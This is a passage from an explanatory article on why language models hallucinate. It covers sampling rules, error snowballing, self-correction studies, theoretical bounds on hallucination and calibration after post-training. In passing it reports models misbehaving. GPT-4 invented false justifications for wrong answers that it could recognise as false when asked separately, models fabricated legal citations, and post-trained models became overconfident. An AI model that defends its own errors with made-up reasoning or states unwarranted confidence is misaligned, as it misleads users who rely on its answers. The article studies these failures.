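| Top-p, *p* = 0.8 | 39% | 32% | 29% | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 32% | 26% | 23% | 19% |

Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, while top-p and min-p adapt to the distribution. If a model gave July 95%, both of these adaptive rules would keep only July at the settings in the table. Developers use truncation because a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that would make the sentence nonsensical. Each is very unlikely, but their combined probability can be high enough to spoil a long text. Truncation removes "Paris" and stray pieces of program code, but it isn't designed to remove a wrong month, which fits the sentence as well as the right one. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so October is the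 only one of the four that could be correct, and two of the three truncation rules in the table discard it.

Greedy decoding helps if the right answer is the most probable one. A model that assigns a 60% probability to the right month will always write it under greedy decoding, but will get it wrong four times in ten when sampling at temperature 1. If a wrong month is the most probable, greedy decoding will repeat that error every time.

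Experiments on accuracy are consistent with this. In a test of contextual reasoning in *MemoReason* (2026), the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct correctly answered almost the same share of questions about real facts at temperature 0 (69.7%) as at 0.5 (69.4%). *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports a larger effect for a small model that answers questions about images, which hallucinated in 34% of its answers with greedy decoding and 43% with min-p. The suggested reason is that truncation still allows lower-ranked candidates to be chosen, and these can have less support in the image than the top one.

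The choice of sampling rule matters a lot at high temperatures. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports that accuracy on mathematics and science questions nearly collapsed under top-p at temperature 2, falling by up to 74% for one small model. A high temperature moves probability to unlikely tokens, so top-p has to keep many more of them to reach its total. Min-p lost accuracy as well. A bad setting can therefore ruin answers that the model would otherwise get right, though changing the settings can't supply a fact the model hasn't stored, such as a person's birthday.

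Software can also limit the model to tokens that keep the output in a required format, such as a date for a database field. This is called grammar-constrained decoding. If the format doesn't allow "I don't know", the model can't abstain, however probable those words were before the restriction.

### Why 32% is not the chance of being right

In every row of the table where the model picks "March", the user sees the same word, whether its probability was 32% or 99%, and the text doesn't mention May, June or October. Later positions can still use attention to access the hidden state from which the model drew "March", so the network may retain some trace of the uncertainty. The user can't see that uncertainty unless the model also writes something like "I'm not sure".

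Seeing the probabilities would help, but the 32% is the chance that "March" comes next in this text, not the chance that the birthday is in March. How close the two are depends on how well the model's probabilities match the facts and on which words it could have used.

Take the sentence "He was born in March". The model might have opened with "His birthday" instead, so suppose "He" had a probability of 0.40, although nothing about that choice is true or false. Give the other tokens these invented values:

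0.40 (He) × 0.95 (was) × 0.98 (born) × 0.90 (in) × 0.32 (March) ≈ **0.11**

The one-word reply "March" had a probability of 32%, while the sentence has 11%, although both make the same claim with the same doubt about the month. Longer answers have even lower probabilities. If each token in a 100-token paragraph has a probability of 95%, the whole paragraph has a probability of 0.6%, even if every statement in it is true.

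The geometric mean removes the penalty for length, but easily predicted words raise it. For the five-word sentence it is 0.64, twice the probability of the month, the only word that could be wrong. In a longer sentence, the easily predicted words would hide the doubt about the month almost completely.

A token can also get a high probability because of what the model has just written. Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, solve problems, and recorded one answer from partway through its reasoning and another from the end. When the two differed, they asked the model to choose between them without labelling which was which. It chose the later answer in more than 95% of cases. When the later answer was wrong and the earlier one right, it almost never switched back. The token for its wrong choice had an average probability that rounded to 100%, which reflected how firmly the model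 followed its own faulty reasoning.

### How one wrong token leads to more

Four months were nearly tied before the model picked "March", but it now computes every later token from text that includes that word. A remark about a spring birthday becomes likely, and one about October becomes very unlikely unless the model first takes "March" back.

Zhang, Press and colleagues gave this effect its usual name in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 a set of 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given state attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. It takes several steps to test whether a number is prime or to trace a route, but a model that opens with the answer has only one pass through its layers to work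 it out. GPT-4 got 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT got 40%.

The models then generated false explanations for their wrong answers. After a wrong "No", no true explanation was possible, and GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9,685. In a new session, it correctly answered that 9,677 is not divisible by 13. When given its false claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own, so most of these claims didn't come from missing knowledge.

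The low scores exaggerate the problem, because every question of a given type had the same right answer, so a model that tended to give the opposite answer got nearly all of them wrong. Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 did not help. Zhang and colleagues argued that top-k and top-p couldn't help either, since they only make a probable opening more probable.

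Many current assistants reason before they answer, so the first word of the answer no longer has to determine its conclusion. Errors can still spread through a long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers by open models. After an unsupported claim, the next claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter version. Unsupported claims may also cluster because some parts of a topic are harder. Chakrabarti restricted the comparison to answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but this only partly ruled out that explanation.

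Larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, although the paper's title suggests that they are less reliable. On one benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest. However, the share of supported claims fell more from the start of an answer to its end in larger models.

Chakrabarti also measured how spread out the next-token distribution was around each fabrication. The spread rose sharply where the fabrication began and fell by half within a single token. In the birthday example, the spread would rise at "March" and drop a word later. Someone who looked only at the later tokens would see confident predictions, even though they build on a mistake.

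### Whether models take errors back

A model can't delete a token, but it can write "Wait, that's wrong" and continue differently. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often three ordinary chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters do this. A model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but give a different birthplace when asked directly. Yang and Jia collected such errors and let the models continue writing after each one. The best model retracted 26% of the errors on one set of questions, and the worst retracted 1.5% on another.

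A probe trained on other questions to detect truth predicted these retractions better than it predicted whether the answers were correct. Pushing the hidden state towards "incorrect" at the end of an answer made the models retract their answers more than 70% of the time. That figure includes retractions of correct answers, so the push did not make the models better at telling which answers were wrong.

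Models can also be less likely to correct an error in their own reply than the same error in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors in one place or the other. On average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference.

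Tsui traces the gap to training data. Typical example answers for chat models contain no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. But most of the inserted errors were easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

Reasoning models correct themselves more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small open models with and without reasoning training. The reasoning models revised a step in 21% to 55% of their responses, and the others in 3% to 15%. When a response to a mathematics problem contained a detected failure, the reasoning models still reached the right answer 41% of the time, against 18% for the others. In such responses to a set of logic questions, the reasoning models did worse,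 reaching the right answer 11% of the time against 25%.

Much of the checking that models write out leaves their answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the reflections that eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Together, the reflections raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This doesn't contradict Nyandwi and colleagues, because Kang and colleagues didn't count corrections a model made to its steps before reaching its first answer.

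Larger reasoning models seem to recover better from planted errors. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step lowered the accuracy of most models by 3.7% to 11.4%, but Qwen3-235B was unaffected. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar exception for DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in that comparison. Both experiments used problems that a model can work through again to check its answer, which isn't possible for a fact such as a person's birthday.

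Reasoning can help or harm answers to factual questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that it helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, partly because writing out related facts helps the model reach the right one. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong man without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order.

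But the related facts can be false. On one set of questions, 41% of the reasoning texts with no false facts led to a right answer, compared with 26% of those with at least one false fact. On another set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for part of the gap. When Gekhman and colleagues compared texts about the same question, the gap was much smaller but still there.

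Models also have trouble recovering from errors in the prompt. *PHRBench* (2026) describes a test of 18 models on science and programming questions with a false statement added to the prompt. Accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower than with a true statement, and GPT-5.2's was 16.9 points lower. The models explicitly corrected the false statement in only 2% to 39% of responses. GPT-5.2 did so in 4%, although its replies were very short and may have left out corrections it made while reasoning.

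In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for but did not find a comparison under matched conditions establishing that any particular method improves reasoning at the expense of factual reliability. The evidence therefore doesn't justify concluding that reasoning makes models less factual.

### Right once and right every time

Models usually sample their answers, so one correct answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this on easy tasks by giving 18 models 544 questions, written in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

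The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every variant. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes the best result, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent tries in a row right only 89% of the time.

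When models got four tries at each task and needed only one success, the same five models scored 100%. They could do the tasks, but not every time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

These figures don't give the error rate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries. This left out the questions that all five models got right every time.

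## Why next-token training produces false statements

A base model that hasn't stored a person's birthday usually writes a date instead of "I don't know". Developers train base models to predict text, and nothing in that training labels statements as true or false. Several mathematical results estimate how often this should make a model wrong, at least in simplified settings.

### What the training loss rewards

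Developers score a base model's predictions with the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the parameters to lower it:

loss = average over training texts of −ln P(text)

Here P(text) is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and ln is the natural logarithm. Since P(text) is a product of token probabilities, the loss on a text is the sum of −ln P(token) over its tokens. A token with a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, one at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 1% adds 4.61.

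The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Take the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is", and suppose that 60% of training texts continue with "visible", which is a myth, and 40% with "invisible". The average loss on the next word depends on how much probability the model gives to the myth:

| Probability of "visible" | Average loss |
|---|---|
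| 90% | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1.42 |

The model in the last row, which nearly always gives the true answer, has the highest loss. Training would push it towards repeating the myth 60% of the time, because that is how often people do.

Deleting the myth from the training text would prevent this error. But a model can learn to make false statements from text that contains no errors at all. Suppose training reaches the first text that gives a certain person's birthday, and nothing earlier hints at the date. Treating the date as a single unit, the model could predict it in several ways:

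- It gives all 365 dates the same probability. The loss is ln 365 ≈ **5.90**.
- It puts 99% on one date and spreads the rest. The expected loss is about **10.47**, because the favoured date is almost always wrong.
- It puts half the probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other half over the dates. The loss is about **6.59**, because this text does give a date.

The even spread is the best prediction of the three, but a date drawn from it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

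*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday to illustrate the conflict between predicting text well and writing true statements. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a model uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of those sentences will be false.

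### Why spelling is easier than birthdays

Modern base models make false statements but rarely misspell a word, although they learn facts and spelling from the same loss. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute this difference to whether the training text contains a pattern to learn. Every text with the word "Greetings" is another example of its spelling, and a grammatical rule learned from some sentences also applies to new ones. Models also seldom get a country's capital wrong, because the training text mentions each capital many times. Other facts follow from a rule, so a model can correctly write that 17 is less than 252,395 even if nobody has written it before.

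If a person's birthday appears in only one obituary in the training data, the model has only one chance to learn it, and other people's birthdays don't help predict it.

Recurrence helps only if the model can represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two words before it. The model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so it gives "her" the same probability in each. Any gain on one sentence is lost on the other, and its average error rate is at least one half. Modern language models are similarly ill-suited to counting letters, because they receive text as tokens rather than individual letters.

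### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala derived a minimum hallucination rate for what they call arbitrary facts, which can't be determined from rules or other facts. What someone ate for lunch and when their birthday is are rough examples. Kalai and Vempala assume ideal training data, in which the documents are independent samples, each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and all the facts are true. The model can then be wrong only about what the documents leave out, so the task is to estimate how much they leave out.

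There is a classic way to do this, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new is:

facts that appear exactly once ÷ all facts in the sample, counting repeats

Suppose a training set contains ten birthday statements. Four give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give the birthday of a different private individual. Three of the ten statements appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next statement will be new is 30%. The estimate works because a statement removed at random is missing from the remaining nine only if it is about a private individual, which happens 30% of the time. The next statement from the same source should be new about equally often. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion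 to 1/√n for a sample of n statements.

If a base model imitates this source, about 30% of its statements will also be about birthdays that are missing from its training set. It has to guess those dates, and nearly all the guesses will be wrong. The birthdays that appeared once serve only to estimate how many are missing, and the estimate would be the same even if the model had memorized all of them.

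The result of Kalai and Vempala makes this precise. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when false statements far outnumber facts and the training set is large. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a perfectly calibrated base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. If the model's miscalibration is 0.05, the minimum falls to about 15%.

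"Calibration" here compares the probability that a model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in natural text, whereas the usual definition compares the confidence of answers with their accuracy. If a model is calibrated, the statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements in natural text. Kalai and Vempala treat different wordings of a fact as one statement, which makes this kind of calibration hard to measure in a real model.

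They also show that this minimum could not be much higher in general. For example, a program could repeat facts from the training set 80% of the time and pick random unseen statements the other 20%. Such a program would be useless as a language model, but it would be nearly calibrated and hallucinate at most 20% of the time.

The theory does not explain every common hallucination. Models invent references, for example, and American lawyers who cited cases that ChatGPT had made up were fined $5,000. Yet most publications appear several times in web text, such as on CVs, institutional pages and indexes, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store them all. A database of titles would fix that, even one built only from the training data.

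### Testing the link with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They took film facts from IMDb, each with two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate was lower than the share of facts seen once, but the theory subtracts miscalibration from that share, and miscalibration also rose.

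Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformers on invented biographies and found the same positive relationship. Then they repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident in those examples and so less calibrated. Hallucination fell by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. They argue that developers should reconsider their usual practice of removing duplicates from training text.

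These experiments support the direction of the effect but don't establish how large it is in a commercial model. The researchers found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. They could also count how often each fact appeared, which is far harder when the training set covers much of the web.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues generalized the result to errors of any kind, including those of a poorly suited model. Their argument rests on a comparison between two tasks. One is to generate a valid statement, and the other is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. They prove that a calibrated model which does badly at judging must also do badly at generating. The argument runs as follows:

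1. Divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid.
2. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn evenly from *E*. Kalai and colleagues call the task Is-It-Valid.
3. Use the language model as a judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, label the statement valid, and otherwise label it an error. (|*E*| is the number of errors.)
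4. Compare the share of wrong labels with the share of errors among the statements the model generates.

The resulting bound is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of items in the Is-It-Valid test that the judge labels wrongly.
- |*V*| is the number of valid statements. When there are many prompts, it is the largest number of valid answers to any one prompt.
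- |*E*| is the number of errors. With many prompts, it is the smallest number of wrong answers to any one prompt, and the threshold in step 3 uses the same number.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

The factor of 2 comes from the way the test counts errors. Errors make up half of the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of it. If the judge wrongly labels an error valid, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

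The judge's other possible mistake is to label a valid statement an error because its probability is too low. If much of the training text falls below the threshold, the same share of a calibrated model's output does too. Little of this low-probability output can be valid, because there are at most |*V*| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be errors. The correction |*V*| ÷ |*E*| accounts for the valid part, and δ accounts for imperfect calibration.

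Suppose a base model answers questions about birthdays, and the training text always gives a date. The model has stored the birthdays of 20% of the people. For everyone else, it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know".

The threshold is 1/364. The stored birthdays have a probability of 100%, so the judge labels them correctly. For the other 80% of people, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge labels even the right date an error. It correctly labels every wrong date an error. Right dates make up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The share of answers above the threshold is 20% for both the training data and the model, so δ is 0.

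err ≥ 2 × 0.4 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ **0.79**

The model's actual error rate is 0.8 × 364/365, or about 0.80, so the bound is nearly exact in this case. If err_iiv were 0, the bound would be slightly negative and therefore useless, because a model that classifies statements accurately can still generate many false ones.

### Why training keeps δ small

The bound would mean little if base models could easily have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy loss prevents this. Suppose 30% of the training text lies above the threshold but 40% of the model's own output does. The loss would fall if the probability of every statement above the threshold were multiplied by a number slightly below 1 and all probabilities were then rescaled to sum to 1, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. They show that δ equals the rate at which the loss changes under this adjustment, so any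 model flexible enough to make it should end up with a small δ. The requirement is quite weak because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of 0.

The earlier result about facts seen once follows as a special case, now with questions and abstentions included. Kalai and colleagues imagine that nature picks each unseen person's birthday only after training has ended. This changes nothing for the model, because its training data contained no information about the date, and it makes clear that no learning method could do better than guess. The bound becomes:

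err ≥ share seen once − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability. The last correction makes the guarantee weaker than the 20% example suggests. With a million training examples and δ = 0, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million, it guarantees at least about 18%.

### Which models the bound covers

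The bound concerns base models that fit the distribution of their training text. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only repeats passages from an error-free training set. Both are consistent with the bound because they predict new text badly. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful exception, a program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and abstain on everything else. The bound implies that a model that never errs must have a large δ wherever err_iiv is large. Post-training can move a model in this direction because its aim is no longer only to match the training text.

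Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not eliminate false statements. Suppose 10% of texts that discuss someone's birthday say the date is unknown. A base model learns to say so about 10% of the time. But those texts reflect what their writers knew, which may differ from what the model has learned.

The result also doesn't depend on next-token prediction as such. One can write any probability distribution over texts as a series of next-token probabilities, so a model that produced whole paragraphs at once would be subject to the same bound if it fitted the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting the distribution. Generating one token at a time can add other errors to these statistical ones, as when a model commits to "No" before working out the answer.

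Some of the simplifications probably make the bound too low, because real training text contains mistakes, a fact can be worded in many ways, and users ask questions unlike those in the training text. Others could make it too high. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts are often slightly predictable, and that documents containing several facts might make hallucination less likely.

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) find that a model that innovates, meaning it gives probability to statements outside its training data, will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They call that probability the model's innovation rate. Their result uses the framework of Kalai and Vempala, in which every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. A model with an innovation rate of zero can't hallucinate, because all the training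 data in this framework is true.

An uncalibrated model thus avoids errors only as far as it sticks to what it has seen. Das and Srivastava also prove that a larger training set alone doesn't remove hallucination as long as the model makes statements it hasn't seen. These conclusions depend on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for statements about what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model can infer new truths from rules.

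### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the reading that language models will always hallucinate, though people sometimes cite these bounds as proof of it. In OpenAI's summary of the later work, Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They consider perfect accuracy impossible because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model that abstains on those questions falls short of 100% accuracy without making a false statement.

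*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a separate argument for inevitability, based on computability theory, the study of what computers can calculate in principle. Using a technique called diagonalization, the paper lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on, which makes every model on the list wrong on at least one question.

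The construction doesn't show how often a model is wrong, since one wrong answer among infinitely many questions would satisfy it. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that no model can be right on every one of infinitely many inputs, but proves that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made negligible. If hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must then be the data or the algorithm. The paper proves only that a suitable combination exists and leaves open whether anyone could realistically assemble it, so its theorem doesn't predict the error rate of an actual assistant either.

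### Avoiding errors at the cost of variety

A model that always abstains avoids errors but is useless, and one that repeats a few safe sentences isn't much better. Theorists have also studied how much a model can generate without ever making an error. They treat the truth as an unknown "language", an infinite set of valid strings, and anything outside the set as a hallucination. The model is given a list of candidate languages, possibly infinite, that includes the right one. It receives more and more examples from the right language and must generate valid strings that weren't among them.

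In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is always possible. For any list of candidate languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, their algorithm eventually produces only new, valid strings. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that identifying the right language is impossible for most such lists. But their algorithm succeeds by covering less and less of the language, and they left open whether an algorithm could avoid errors and still cover all of it.

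For example, suppose the strings are numbers, and the model has seen 4, 8 and 16. The language might be the powers of two from 4 upwards, the multiples of four, or all even numbers. The model can safely produce 32, which belongs to all three. Producing 6 is correct only if the language is the even numbers, but if the model never produces 6, it will miss part of that language. With three candidates, further examples would show which is right, since a 6 would appear sooner or later if 6 were valid. With infinitely many candidates, there may always be another one that fits every example seen so far.

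Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) answered the open question in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They call a model consistent if, as its training set grows, the probability that it can produce anything invalid goes to zero, and say it has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen valid string goes to one. They proved that, for most lists of candidate languages, no algorithm can achieve both with a large class of models, including those based on next-token prediction.

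This definition of consistency is very strict. A model fails if it gives any probability to a single invalid string, and softmax gives every token some probability unless a truncation rule removes it. For users, one error in a billion answers is very different from one in ten, but the definition treats them alike. The definition of breadth is equally strict, and few users need an assistant that could produce every true statement.

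Later papers relaxed these definitions. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, shows when several weaker kinds of breadth are possible. Many of them become equally hard if the algorithm must also settle on a final model instead of changing it indefinitely. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires the model to achieve breadth in a timely way. Under that requirement, strong impossibility results apply to models that must avoid all errors, but allowing a small amount of hallucination makes breadth possible.

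*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list of languages for which a model gains no breadth no matter how much it hallucinates. For other lists in the paper, a model must hallucinate at a certain rate to generate successfully at all. The trade-off between hallucination and breadth therefore depends on which languages are possible, and nobody has worked it out for ordinary questions and answers.

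The impossibility result of Kalavasis and colleagues assumes that the model is trained only on valid examples, as it would be in pretraining on error-free text. They prove that a model also trained on strings labelled as invalid can achieve both consistency and breadth for any numbered list of languages. In the example, learning that 6 is invalid would rule out the even numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training can provide these labels. In practice, that feedback comes from raters and automatic graders, which can mark a statement as false only if they detect that it is.

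## How well a model's probabilities match its accuracy

The error bounds for base models assume that pretraining leaves a model roughly calibrated. Experiments mostly support this assumption for base models, but support it much less for the assistants that developers make from them.

### Multiple-choice questions

Token-level confidence is easiest to test on multiple-choice questions, because a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues gave such questions to Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The prompt labelled the options with letters, and the researchers compared the probability of each letter with how often that option was correct. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.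 Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

These results depended on the question format. A model that doesn't see the options may split its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing the listed options is apparently easier than judging whether any of them is right. The models also had trouble judging their own answers. Without worked examples, they typically gave "True" a probability close to 50%.

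OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a similar test on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. The two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice exam questions, so post-training seems to have changed the probabilities a lot without much effect on how often the top option was right.

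Kadavath and colleagues found the same kind of damage in models trained on human preferences, and largely repaired it on three sets of questions by raising the temperature to 2.5. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and B's logit is 5 higher than A's. At temperature 1, B's probability is 99%. Raising the temperature to 2.5 reduces the difference to 2 and B's probability to 88%. B is still the top option, so accuracy doesn't change. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

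Later studies disagree about which part of post-training worsens calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning worsened it and that preference training added little further harm. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning on example answers reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, while two methods based on rewards or preferences made its confidence less reliable. The training data may explain part of the disagreement, since calibration in the 2023 experiments worsened more with poorly distributed synthetic examples and with longer training.

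The same probability can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical exam questions, answers given a probability of about 96% were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% of the time for GPT-3.5.

### Measuring confidence in open answers

When a question has no lettered options, such as one about someone's birthday, a model can word the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple therefore tested semantic confidence. For each of up to 10,000 questions, they put five worked examples in the prompt, sampled 50 replies at temperature 1 and grouped the replies by meaning. They then compared the largest group's share of the replies with how often that group's answer matched the reference answer.

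If 35 of the 50 replies give July, 9 give March and 6 give May, the answer is July and the confidence is 70%. A lower temperature would inflate that share.

Nakkiran and colleagues report a smoothed version of ECE, which blends answers of similar confidence instead of sorting them into groups with sharp boundaries. It can be interpreted in much the same way as standard ECE.

### Why pretraining might produce calibration

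Pretraining never compares the share of replies that say July with how often such answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that calibration emerges anyway because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss. A similar reason keeps δ small in the error bounds.

Suppose that when a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer matches the training text only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on how probability is split between the top answer and the rest is lowest when these two percentages are equal. Lowering the top answer's probability to 60% and raising the others proportionally would reduce this part of the loss from about 0.70 to 0.67.

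The model can make this improvement without learning new facts, just by lowering the probability of its top answer whenever that probability is 70%.

The full argument has three steps, and only one of them has a complete proof:

- A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this, along with a version for models that are nearly calibrated.
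- Pretraining removes any excess loss that the model could easily learn to remove. This is an assumption. Earlier theorists proved a related result for neural networks, but nobody has proved it for the training of language models.
- The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. Here the proof covers only part of the claim. It shows that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment, given these predictions, but not that training would find it.

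The third step is needed because a model can't change the share of July directly. It has to change the probability of each token, including opening words that don't yet name a month. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the new probability of a token is proportional to:

old probability × (1 + (*r* − 1) × *g*)

Here *r* is the factor applied to the top answer, and *g* is the chance that the reply will end up giving that answer if this token comes next. To bring July from 70% down to 60%, *r* must be about 0.64. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the opening tokens change as follows:

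| Opening token | Chance of ending with July (*g*) | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| "July" | 100% | × 0.86 |
| "March" | 0% | × 1.33 |
| "His" | 70% | × 1.00 |

"His" keeps its probability because it doesn't favour any month. The model then has to make a similar correction later in the sentence, where it names the month. At each point it needs an estimate of *g*. It could plausibly have one for a trivia question, but that is much less likely for a long mathematics problem, where the model may be unable to predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

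This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training with a different loss can break the calibration, and so can chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Models answered with a short phrase or a full sentence, and on the mathematics problems also with chain-of-thought.

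On all four datasets, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The wording made little difference, as the theory predicts for a measure based on meaning. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

The calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on the competition-level problems show how large the differences can be:

| Parameters | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, chain-of-thought | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, chain-of-thought |
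|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
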